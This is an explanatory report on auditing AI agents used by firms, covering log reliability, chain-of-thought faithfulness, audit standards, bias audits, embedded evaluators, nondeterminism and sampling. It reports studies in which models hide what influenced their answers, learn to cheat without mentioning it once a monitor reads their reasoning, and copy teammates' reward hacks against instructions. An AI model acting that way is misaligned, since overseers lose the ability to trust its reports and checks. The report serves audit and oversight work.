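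The software that writes an agent's log usually follows fixed rules, as Horizon did, and it can contain the same kinds of bugs. Suppose the insurer's log shows that the agent asked a customer for a receipt and that she never replied, but she says no request arrived. If a court presumes that the log is right, she has to prove a fault in a system she has never seen. It would be fairer to make the insurer show that the log is reliable, by disclosing known faults, who could edit the entries, and whether the mail server's records agree. In January 2025, the UK's Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption about computers.

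The case does not count against keeping records, because Fujitsu's internal error reports were among the subpostmasters' best evidence in 2019. The Post Office resisted disclosing them until it had to.

### Whether an agent's stated reasons are its real ones

Even a complete and accurate log of an agent's actions does not show why the agent took them. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a firm can store this text, but it may not be a reliable record of why the agent acted.

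In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had evidently influenced it, so an honest account would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, the written reasoning gave some other route to the answer.

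These percentages apply to cases where the researchers had planted an influence, so they do not mean that three quarters of all stated reasons are false. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for contradictions without planting hints. They asked models whether one thing was larger or later than another, then swapped the two things and asked again. Some models answered "yes" both times and gave a plausible argument for each answer. GPT-4o mini did something like this in 13% of question pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it reasoned at length, in 0.04%. This method catches only reasoning that leads to contradictory answers, so the true rate of misleading reasons may be higher.

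An explanation a model gives afterwards may be less reliable still. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard school method of adding the units and carrying the one. It had presumably learned that explanation from human writing. An agent asked why it refused a claim could likewise produce the explanation a claims handler would normally give.

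Stated reasoning is still useful. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to look for cheating by another on programming tasks. They report that the monitor caught about 95% of the cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning and about 60% when it saw only the actions. However, when they trained the monitored model to avoid reasoning that looked bad, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) found that models that reason for longer are generally easier to monitor.

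All these models have since been replaced, so their exact rates may not hold for the agents that firms now use. The studies still support treating stored reasoning as a lead. An investigator should look into it if an agent's reasoning mentions that a customer writes in poor English, but learns very little if the reasoning never mentions this.

An agent's inaccurate account of its reasons is a serious problem for an American lender, which must disclose the factors it actually considered. If an agent refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode but writes that the income was too low, a lender that copies this into its letter gives an inaccurate reason, and its records appear to support it. The safest solution is to have the agent collect documents and a fixed scoring formula make the decision, because anyone can calculate which factors in a formula lowered the score.

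If the agent does decide, the lender can test the stated reason by running the application again with one thing changed. If the stated reason was low income, but raising the income does not alter the refusal and changing the postcode does, the stated reason was wrong. Because an agent's answers can vary between runs, the lender would have to run each version of the application many times. It would also need the complete inputs and the same version of the model, which the supplier may have withdrawn. Even then, the test would show which changes affect the outcome without fully explaining how the model reached it, though that is probably enough for giving accurate reasons.

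### Human notes as the alternative

Human reviewers' notes may be no better than an agent's log. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a deployment of agents that check the identity of people applying for a consumer credit product in the United States. Before the agents, automated rules and human reviewers handled around 100 cases a day, and each case typically took two to three days. The reviewers worked across several systems and wrote free-form notes. In only some cases could the firm reconstruct from these notes why it had referred or rejected an applicant, so it risked sending out inaccurate reasons.

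The agents followed a set sequence of checks and recorded the result of each in a standard format. They resolved about four in five cases on the same day and sent the rest to people. Guda and colleagues report that, in the firm's internal reviews, the new records consistently met the requirements for documenting refusals.

The first version of the agents' records logged each use of a tool without linking it to a case, so an auditor who started with a rejected applicant could not find the checks behind the rejection. To fix this, the developers had to change every tool to pass along a case number and then retest each one. Including the case number from the beginning would have taken much less work.

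The agents also applied an outdated policy for some time, so some applicants had to complete an extra identity check that the firm had dropped. Internal auditors, rather than the system's own monitoring, found the error. The updated policy was still waiting for a person to approve it for the agents' use. Guda and colleagues describe this approval step both as a cause of the delay and as part of the later remedy, so the order of events is unclear. A record of which version the agents used lets an auditor identify the affected cases, but someone has to compare it with the policy in force to notice the error.

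About one in nine applicants had only one working contact channel and could not pass the two-step login. They never entered the process, so there was no case for an auditor to reconstruct. Even perfect records of every decision would omit people turned away at login.

This account comes from the system's developers, and the firm's records are confidential. The developers don't report how many human or agent files failed review. They also compare poor human notes with an agent trail they had redesigned for audit. The gap might have been much smaller if the firm had given its reviewers a form with required fields.

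People's stated reasons are not reliable either. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked participants to choose the more attractive of two faces, then sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Participants missed most of the swaps and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. A claims handler's note may likewise contain a respectable reason that came to mind after the decision. A well-built agent log should be a better record of what happened than most human notes, but both are weak evidence of why it happened. The handler can be questioned under oath, but the agent is easier to test because, unlike the handler, it can be run 50 times on the same claim with one detail changed.

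### The privacy cost of keeping everything

Logging everything would avoid missing fields but put sensitive data at risk. For the insurer, six months of complete records would cover about 1.8 million claims and include photographs of people's homes, bank details and occasional medical information, such as a mention of insulin. A thief who broke into the archive would get all of it. The records would also show how long each reviewer spent on every file, which would help detect careless approval but amount to close surveillance of employees.

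The GDPR requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. An auditor's need can justify recording a lot of data, but the possibility that data might be useful one day is a poor justification. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest selective recording, redaction and encryption, but do not show which of these would leave a log good enough for an audit.

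Zhao's method helps somewhat, because a firm that has decided which claims it wants to prove can keep the fields those claims require and drop the others. The mail gateway, for example, needs to record the recipient and a hash of the attachment (a fingerprint of the file), but not the attachment itself. The hash can later prove that a surviving copy matches the file the agent sent, but if no copy survives, it can't show what the file contained.

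The lender in Guda and colleagues' account reduced the personal data in its model's logs. Its software extracted only the necessary fields from each document and replaced identifying details with codes before passing the fields to the model. The agents therefore could not handle cases that depended on anything else in the document, and those went to people.

The insurer could keep a short record of each claim for several years, with the amount, the policy clause, the versions of the agent and its instructions, and any approvals. It could delete the photographs and emails sooner, perhaps once the period for complaints had passed. An auditor could then still check whether the agent had stayed within its limits, but nobody could decide the claim again, because the photograph of the cracked screen would be gone. The insurer could keep the full file for a random sample of claims so that reviewers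 could measure past error rates. However, a customer outside the sample who discovered a mistake late would have to rely on her own copies.

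## How auditors test automated systems

Records are of little use until someone independent checks them. Financial auditors have checked computerised accounts for decades and long ago stopped examining every transaction. Their method suits software that behaves the same way every time, but it suits AI agents less well and covers only part of what matters when a system makes decisions about people.

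### From checking entries to checking controls

Auditors could once compare every entry in a small company's books with a receipt. As companies grew, this became too expensive, and auditors began to rely on samples and on internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent or catch errors. If a company reliably refuses to pay for goods that never arrived, its auditor can examine fewer payments.

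The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, led auditors of larger listed companies to give an opinion on the controls themselves. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises these auditors. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, an auditor first considers whether a control would prevent or detect significant errors if it operated as intended, then tests whether it does operate that way.

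The standard ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they usually provide. From least to most, they are asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking staff is never enough alone. The auditor also may not conclude that a control works just because the accounts contain no visible errors. By the same reasoning, an insurer cannot show that its agent is under control by citing a low number of customer complaints.

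An employee may check invoices carefully on Monday and skip the check on Friday, so auditors test a manual control more than once. For a control that people perform many times a day, audit firms often examine 25 or more instances from the year. If the auditor picks 25 at random and all of them pass, the auditor can be about 90% confident that the control fails less than 9% of the time. That assurance is fairly modest, and the auditor must repeat the work the next year.

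A program that blocks one duplicate invoice should block the next one too, so auditors often test an automated control with a single example of each type of case. The PCAOB generally considers automated controls less risky than manual ones, provided that the company's general IT controls work, meaning the controls over who can access the system, who can change its programs and how staff run it.

### Carrying last year's result forward

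The PCAOB lets auditors rely on an earlier test of an automated control through a method called benchmarking. An auditor first tests the control thoroughly to set a baseline. The next year, the auditor tests the general IT controls again and verifies that the automated control has not changed. If both checks succeed, the auditor may conclude that the automated control still works and does not need to be retested.

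As a result, auditors rely mostly on change control and the other controls around the program, rather than on the program itself. If a programmer can edit the live system without leaving a trace, last year's test is very weak evidence of how the program works today, even if nobody edited it.

For a control to be suitable for benchmarking under AS 2201, the auditor should be able to match it to a defined program that rarely changes. There should also be a reliable report of when the company last compiled the program, meaning converted its source code into the version that runs. Purchased software is especially suitable if the supplier does not let customers modify the code.

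An unchanged program can still stop working properly. For example, a program that calculates interest depends on a table of rates, which somebody may alter. Changes in the business can also make a program fail. The PCAOB gives the example of a control that assumes a file contains only positive amounts and fails once the company starts recording credits as negative amounts. Auditors therefore need to set a new baseline from time to time, though the standard does not specify how often.

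### Matching an invoice, an order and a receipt

Suppose the insurer orders 100 replacement phones at $200 each. Its accounting software pays the supplier only if the price on the invoice matches the purchase order and the quantity matches the warehouse's receipt. The software allows a difference of 2%, or $400 on this order.

The auditor might begin by following one real purchase from the order to the payment, a procedure called a walkthrough. The auditor would then submit five test invoices to cover the main cases: one that matches, one that charges $210 per phone, one for 100 phones when only 90 arrived, one with no receipt, and one that the company has already paid. The software should pay the first and block the other four. If it does, the auditor has good evidence about how it will treat thousands of similar invoices.

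Testing the general IT controls takes more work. The auditor finds out who can alter the program or the 2% setting, and checks that these people cannot also approve payments. The auditor also checks a sample of the year's changes for a request, a test and an authorisation. The sample should come from a list the system generates, because a list kept by the programmers could leave out changes they never recorded.

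A year later, the auditor tests the general controls again and checks when the program last changed. If it hasn't changed since the original test, the auditor doesn't need to repeat the test of the five invoices. But the auditor should also check the tolerance setting, because somebody could have raised it from 2% to 20% without changing the program. The supplier could then overcharge by $4,000 on this order.

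Even a perfect match does not prove that the phones exist. If a warehouse employee records a delivery that never happened and splits the payment with the supplier, all three documents will still match. The PCAOB acknowledges that people can defeat controls by colluding and managers can override them.

### An agent in place of the matching program

Suppose the insurer replaces the matching program with an agent. The agent can read invoices in any layout and work out that "handset, black, 128 GB" on the invoice is the "standard staff phone" on the order. This is useful because suppliers' paperwork is usually inconsistent.

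When an AI agent performs the control, testing five invoices is no longer enough, because handling one correctly is much weaker evidence that it will handle the next correctly. Benchmarking is also hard to justify, because the control depends on a combination of a model, instructions, tools and whatever the agent reads as it works, rather than on a defined program with a compilation date. The supplier may update the model. Even if nothing changes, the agent may handle the same invoice differently a second time, a problem covered in the next section.

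Benchmarking relies on a program being stable, and an AI agent can be unstable even when no human is involved. It would therefore be a mistake to benchmark an agent as an "entirely automated" control under AS 2201, although the standard could be read that way because it dates from 2007 and does not mention AI agents. An auditor would do better to test the agent like an employee, sampling its work repeatedly across the year, and to keep benchmarking for the fixed software around it. A cap on payments, for example, is as easy to test around an agent as anywhere else. The insurer can therefore make its audit cheaper and more convincing by moving as many rules as possible out of the agent's instructions and into ordinary code.

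Most firms will rent the model from a supplier, which raises a further problem that accountants already know from outsourced payroll. The company's auditor can rely on a report from another auditor who has tested the supplier's controls, but the PCAOB sets conditions. A report that only describes the controls is not evidence that they work. If the tests ended well before the date of the company's own assessment, the auditor has to find out what the supplier has changed since. If the supplier updates the model every few weeks, even a report from September may be out of date by December. The company can also test the supplier's work itself by having staff redo a selection of cases, which is probably more useful.

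### COSO's guidance on generative AI

Companies need a framework for judging their controls, and most American listed companies use one from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a joint body of five accounting and auditing associations. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)*, published in February 2026, applies this framework to AI. The guidance is not binding, but auditors and companies will probably use it because the PCAOB has no equivalent.

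COSO sorts uses of generative AI into eight types, including the autonomous execution of tasks, in which agents carry out several steps with little human input. For this type, COSO wants a named person to be responsible for each process. Before changing how an agent routes work, the company should simulate the change and have more than one person approve it. It should also test unusual cases, show users why the agent sent a task where it did, and check afterwards whether the agent followed policy.

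COSO is particularly concerned about segregation of duties, the rule that one person should not control incompatible steps, such as adding a new supplier and paying it. Companies enforce this rule through employees' access rights. An agent with access to both systems could do both steps without the collusion that two employees would need.

In COSO's example for this type, an AI system sends audit documents to reviewers according to their expertise. It sends one project to a junior employee because of a wrong label. The company then requires a second check before the system routes high-risk documents. This is sensible, but most of COSO's controls for autonomous tasks concern where work goes and who may change the rules. They help much less with testing whether an agent reached the right conclusion about a claim.

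The guidance is more useful on outputs that vary. COSO tells companies to treat an AI system's outputs as claims that need validation, and suggests that they may have to redefine a control failure. A company might set acceptable ranges for accuracy, bias, data leaks and other measures instead of a single pass or fail. For instance, the insurer could accept wrongful refusals in up to 1% of insurance claims, but no payments to unverified accounts.

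Such ranges are more realistic for an agent than a demand for perfection, which auditing has never required. Under AS 2201, a control can be effective despite occasional deviations. However, COSO does not specify how much error is acceptable. If the insurer sets its limit at 5% and the agent makes mistakes in 4% of claims, an auditor who tests only against that limit will report a success even though 400 customers a day get a wrong decision.

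Under COSO's guidance, human approval can reduce the need to test an AI system only if the approver checks more than the AI's output. Suppose an AI system matches accounting entries to supporting documents, and a manager approves them after looking only at the AI's output. COSO counts this as reliance on the AI, so the company needs the same standard of evidence as for any other control over its accounts, including the prompt, settings, model version and a justified sample. If an employee independently repeats the matching for all or a sample of the entries, the company is not relying on the AI and may need less evidence.

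In one of COSO's examples, an agent may record a match in the accounts by itself only if its confidence is above a tested threshold and the match breaks no policy. People handle the rest. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and the company then checks a sample of the results. The weak point is the confidence score, because a wrong match with a high score will pass the threshold. The company has to test whether high-scoring matches are correct, and keep testing as the invoices change.

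### Using software to check every transaction

Auditors can also use software to examine all of a company's transactions instead of a sample. The PCAOB has amended its standards to cover this practice, which it calls technology-assisted analysis. The changes apply to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for most companies the first audits affected will cover 2026, and auditors will finish them in early 2027.

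The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) gives the example of an auditor whose software matches every approved purchase order with its invoice and payment, and may flag hundreds of mismatches. Under the proposed rules, the auditor has to determine whether the mismatches indicate errors in the accounts or weaknesses in the controls. The auditor can sometimes deal with them as a group, for example if they all come from changes in exchange rates, but grouping them may be inappropriate if they are unrelated.

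A complete check can still give the wrong result if the data is wrong. Much of the information that companies give auditors comes from outside sources, such as customers' orders or bank records, and the company could have altered it after receiving it. The amendments therefore require the auditor to understand where such information came from and how the company handled it, and to test either that handling or the controls over it. An analysis that finds no mismatches may also not be enough. The SEC notice suggests that an auditor who has matched every invoice to a shipment may still need to examine a sample of customers' orders and payments.

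The amendments do not specifically address AI, but the method would suit an agent's records well. If the insurer's log holds the necessary fields, an auditor could check all 10,000 daily claims for payments over the cap or missing approvals, and would then have time to examine a sample of refusals by hand.

The PCAOB has been slower to address AI itself. Board member Christina Ho said in November 2025 that it had fallen behind, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). In spring 2026, dozens of people and organisations sent the board suggestions for its agenda, and AI was among the main demands, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026). For now, auditors have to apply standards written for older software.

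### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

An auditor can check a payment against an invoice, but there may be no document that proves whether the police should have patrolled a particular street or whether an applicant deserved an interview. Auditors of a system that makes these kinds of decisions can examine how the organisation manages it, measure how its decisions differ between groups, or do both.

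The Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits the Dutch central government, mainly did the first in 2022. It picked nine algorithms that government bodies were using and that affected citizens or businesses, ranging from simple decision rules to more complex models. The auditors assessed each one on governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, and general IT controls, and considered ethical questions throughout. The general IT controls, including who had access and how the organisation managed changes, were much the same as in a financial audit.

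Three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. The other six had faults that exposed the government to risks such as poor control over the algorithm's performance, bias, data leaks and unauthorised access. The police had not checked for bias in a system that predicted where and when crime was likely. The office responsible for identity data used an outside supplier's algorithm to assess passport photographs, but the two had not agreed on who was responsible for what.

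The Court audited only nine algorithms and did not choose them at random, so the result does not mean that two thirds of Dutch government algorithms were faulty. A missing bias check also does not prove that a system was biased. The audit does show that an outsider can examine quite different systems against one set of requirements and find specific faults for the responsible body to correct. In a later inquiry by the Court, published in October 2024, 70 public bodies reported 433 AI systems and had not assessed the risks of more than half of them.

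A good process can also produce unfair results, which auditors can find only by measuring outcomes. The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, gave larger grants to students who had left home, and used their age, type of education and distance from their parents' address to choose which of them to check. It did not use ethnicity, but investigations published in 2024 found that the checks fell disproportionately on students with a migration background. The agency had no data on students' backgrounds, so the nonprofit Algorithm Audit used figures from the national statistics office. The government apologised and later set aside €61 million to compensate students. As with Robodebt, auditors who checked only whether the agency followed its own rules could have missed the problem.

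### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 male applicants and 36 of 150 female applicants. The rates are 30% and 24%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.8. The auditor also calculates impact ratios for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these with sex.

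The ratio doesn't measure whether the tool picks good employees, and a tool that selected people at random would get excellent ratios. The law doesn't require a test for discrimination by age or disability. It also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very poor result and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The law relies on publicity to change behaviour, which can work only if employers publish their results.

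For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, much as a job applicant might, for the required bias audits and notices to candidates. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer that lets managers overrule the software can conclude that it needs no audit. An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is ignoring the law. Employers with poor results also have the strongest reason to decide that the law does not apply to them, so the published audits are probably not typical.

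New York City did not do much better at finding violations. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, mainly waited for complaints and received two in two years. When the state auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls did not reach the right place. The department had found one case of non-compliance among the 32 companies it reviewed, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

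A candidate who never learns that software rejected her cannot complain about it. Edelman's worry about symbolic compliance applies here, but many employers in New York did not make even a symbolic effort to comply. A stronger law would require every large employer to declare whether it uses such tools, make false declarations an offence, and have the city check some declarations at random.

### Who pays, what the auditor sees and who edits the report

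Companies choose and pay their financial auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. American law reduces this problem but does not remove it. A committee of the board hires the auditor, so that managers do not choose their own auditor. The audit firm may not sell the company certain other services, and its lead partner must change every five years. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firm's work.

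Under AS 2201, an auditor who cannot do the necessary work, for example because the company withholds evidence, must either withdraw or decline to give an opinion and explain why. An auditor who declines must not list the completed procedures, because the list could distract readers from the missing opinion. Either outcome would seriously embarrass a listed company, so managers usually hand over the documents.

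Auditors under New York's hiring law are in a weaker position. They must not have helped build, sell or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. But the employer or vendor normally pays them and supplies the data, and an employer may sometimes rely on data from other companies' applicants. The Netherlands Court of Audit and the State Comptroller are much more independent because they have public funding and legal powers to obtain information, but they can examine only a few systems.

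### Evaluators inside AI companies

In late 2026, leading AI developers began to let outside evaluators work in their offices. This matters to firms that use agents because they depend on models they can't inspect themselves. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Six of them work on site, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

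OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes narrower agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce has six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can remove confidential information from the reports and ask for delays in publication. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) both describe the pilot as falling short of that promise.

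Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model cannot reveal problems that arise earlier, while the company is developing the model or using it internally. Financial auditors follow a transaction through a company for much the same reason. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees, and the two groups have similar opportunities to see how decisions are made.

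Bank examiners have legal authority. A bank cannot send them away, it pays their agency's fees whatever they conclude, and the agency can order it to change. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could withdraw any power METR has, and that METR's staff have closer social ties to AI companies than accounting rules would allow. METR disclosed those ties itself. One advantage of METR's agreement over bank supervision is that METR can publish, whereas examiners' reports on individual banks are confidential.

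How to fund independent evaluators is not yet settled. Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators who own shares in the company or depend on it financially. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the company and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it benefits when they trust the technology, even if it owns no shares in Anthropic. A public body could instead fund evaluators through a levy on all AI developers, so that no company would need to finance its own.

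Readers can at least learn some of the limits on this work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. This resembles an auditor's duty to disclose a restriction, except that Apollo may still publish conclusions about the parts it saw. METR (2026) reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report, then revised its review because Anthropic planned to change the report. It published both versions with a list of the differences. This is a good practice for any auditor who shows a draft to the company, since readers can see what changed as a result.

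### What an audit opinion assures

An auditor who judges a company's financial controls effective has reasonable assurance, but not certainty, that the controls had no material weakness on a particular date. A material weakness is a fault, or a combination of faults, that leaves a reasonable possibility of a significant error in the accounts. The opinion covers the controls as a whole rather than each one, and it does not extend to the following year. Its standard wording includes a warning that controls may become inadequate as conditions change, which matters more when a supplier can replace the model behind an agent.

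The opinion also covers only the company's accounts, not how it treats the people it deals with. The insurer's 50 wrongful refusals a day, at $60 each, add up to about $1.1 million a year. Auditors often start by treating errors of about 5% of pre-tax profit as significant, so an insurer with $100 million in pre-tax profit could have errors of around $5 million before its auditor worried much about the total. The auditor could do everything the standard requires, give the insurer a clean opinion and never learn about the refusals. To find them, somebody would have to audit the claims decisions themselves, using an error limit based on what customers can bear.

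## Are AI agents consistent enough to judge from a sample?

To find out how the insurer's agent treats customers, a reviewer has to redo its decisions, and nobody can do that for 10,000 claims a day. A random sample of a few hundred claims can rule out frequent errors but not rare ones. It is also weak evidence about next month if the agent, or the other agents it works with, may behave differently by then.

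### Repeatability, like treatment and stability

An agent can be consistent in several ways, and a firm has to measure each one differently. Repeatability means that the same input gives the same result. The insurer can measure it by running one claim 50 times and counting the different outcomes. Like treatment means that the agent decides similar cases alike. The insurer can test this by changing a detail that should not matter, such as the customer's name or the wording of her email. Stability means that the agent's decisions stay the same after somebody updates the model or edits its instructions. The insurer can check this by running a fixed set of past claims through every new version.

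An agent can do well on one of these measurements and badly on another. An agent that refuses every claim with a handwritten receipt is perfectly repeatable, but it treats two customers with the same cracked phone differently if only one of them has a handwritten receipt. An agent whose answers vary at random may still be stable on average, refusing 12% of the test claims both before and after an update, even though the refused claims are different.

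Poor repeatability barely reduces a sample's accuracy. A random sample estimates the share of wrong decisions equally well whether a fixed rule or chance produced them. Instability is a much bigger problem, because the sample then describes an agent that the insurer no longer uses.

### Why the same claim can get two answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every token it could write next, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks an unlikely token. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely one, so the same claim should always get the same answer.

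Even a model set to always pick the most likely token often gives different outputs for the same input, because computers round numbers, and the order in which they add them can change the total. A computer that keeps three digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 100, since it rounds down after each step. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101. A supplier's server handles many customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions inside the model. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may change.

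Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, asked an open model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in Queens, New York, and eight in New York City. When they changed the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 responses were identical. In one test, this change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

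A supplier can therefore remove this kind of variation if it accepts slower service, but an insurer that rents the model usually cannot. Some models do not let customers set the temperature. Agents can also vary for reasons outside the model. For example, a search may return different documents on Tuesday than on Monday.

### Repeated trials of agents

Most differences between the Feynman texts were harmless, but an insurer needs to know how often the outcome changes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. In one of two sets of tasks, the models acted as airline customer service agents, changing bookings and issuing refunds. In the other, they answered questions that required web searches and work with files. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where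 the supplier allowed it.

For a single task, their outcome consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds in five out of five attempts scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, so the score is useful only alongside the agent's accuracy.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both sets of tasks. Across attempts, agents mostly chose the same kinds of action but in a different order, which makes their logs harder to compare. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more.

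They also came close to testing whether models treat like cases alike, by rewording each instruction in five ways that kept its meaning. Most models coped well with failing tools and changed data formats, but many did worse on the reworded instructions. If the insurer's agent has the same weakness, a customer's choice of words could affect whether she gets paid.

Over the 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy. In the airline tasks, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, although the newest models broke the rules far less often. The airline results cover only 26 tasks, because the other 24 in the original set contained errors, and each task set was tested with only one agent design. The results are a better reason for firms to measure consistency separately from accuracy than a basis for predicting any insurer's error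 rate.

An agent can have a high average success rate and still be unreliable. If it has a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt, it will succeed five times in a row only 59% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues think such an agent could be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone.

### What 300 clean claims prove

Suppose reviewers reopen 300 randomly chosen claims and find no errors. If the agent's true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, or about 4.9% when p is 1%. The insurer can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. The rule of three approximates this upper limit by dividing three by the number of error-free cases.

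A rate of 1% still allows up to 100 bad settlements a day among 10,000 claims. The insurer needs about 3,000 clean cases to show that the rate is below 0.1%, or ten bad settlements a day, and about 30,000 to show that it is below one a day. Reviewers who reopen 200 claims a day would need a day and a half to show that the rate is below 1%, 15 working days to show that it is below 0.1%, and 150 to show that there is less than one bad settlement a day. An insurer that rents its model can't count on having the same model for that long.

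These figures also assume that the reviewers find no errors. If they find one in 300 claims, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, and they would need about 470 claims with only one error to bring it back below 1%. The insurer must fix the sample size beforehand, because a firm that keeps drawing new samples will eventually get one with no errors.

The limit of 1% applies to all claims combined. If 2% of customers write in poor English, a sample of 300 will include about six of them. Even if those six cases contain no errors, the error rate for that group could still be as high as 39%. To judge how the agent treats these customers, the insurer has to draw a separate sample of their claims.

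The calculation assumes that reviewers select claims at random, that errors occur independently, that the system does not change, and that reviewers recognise a bad decision when they open one. Random selection is the easiest condition to meet. The insurer should draw claims from its website's list of everything received, not from complaints or the agent's own log.

### Errors that arrive together

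Independence is harder to ensure. Suppose an agent makes no errors except on one day in 50, when a fault makes it wrong in half of that day's claims. Its average error rate is 1%. If the insurer draws all 300 claims from a single day, it has a 98% chance of finding no errors, compared with 5% if the same number of errors were spread evenly. Drawing the claims from the whole year would solve this problem for the past year, but it would not show whether a new fault will appear later.

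*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found in 17 experiments on programming tasks that agents working together can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each task's tests included one that expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions prohibited agents from writing code to get around the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

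Among agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7% cheated when they worked alone. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' earlier submissions, where software had labelled those that passed the tests "accepted". Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

Even a very large sample with no cheating can mislead if its cases differ from those being judged. Vaid planted one cheater in each network of 256 agents and let each agent see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In networks working on a different problem, the agents followed the rule all 3,055 times. By the rule of three, that result would put the cheating rate below 0.1%, but on the first problem the rate reached 30% when honest agents posted no warnings.

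The effect varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a firm should not assume that Claude models are generally immune. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems that an honest agent could not pass, so the results may not apply to different work, such as settling a claim for spoiled food.

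Still, the insurer could create similar conditions without meaning to. Suppose 20 copies of its agent use a shared file of settled claims as examples. One copy marks a missing receipt as "seen", and the payment software accepts the claim. The claim then enters the file, giving the other copies an example of a shortcut that worked, labeled as accepted by the company.

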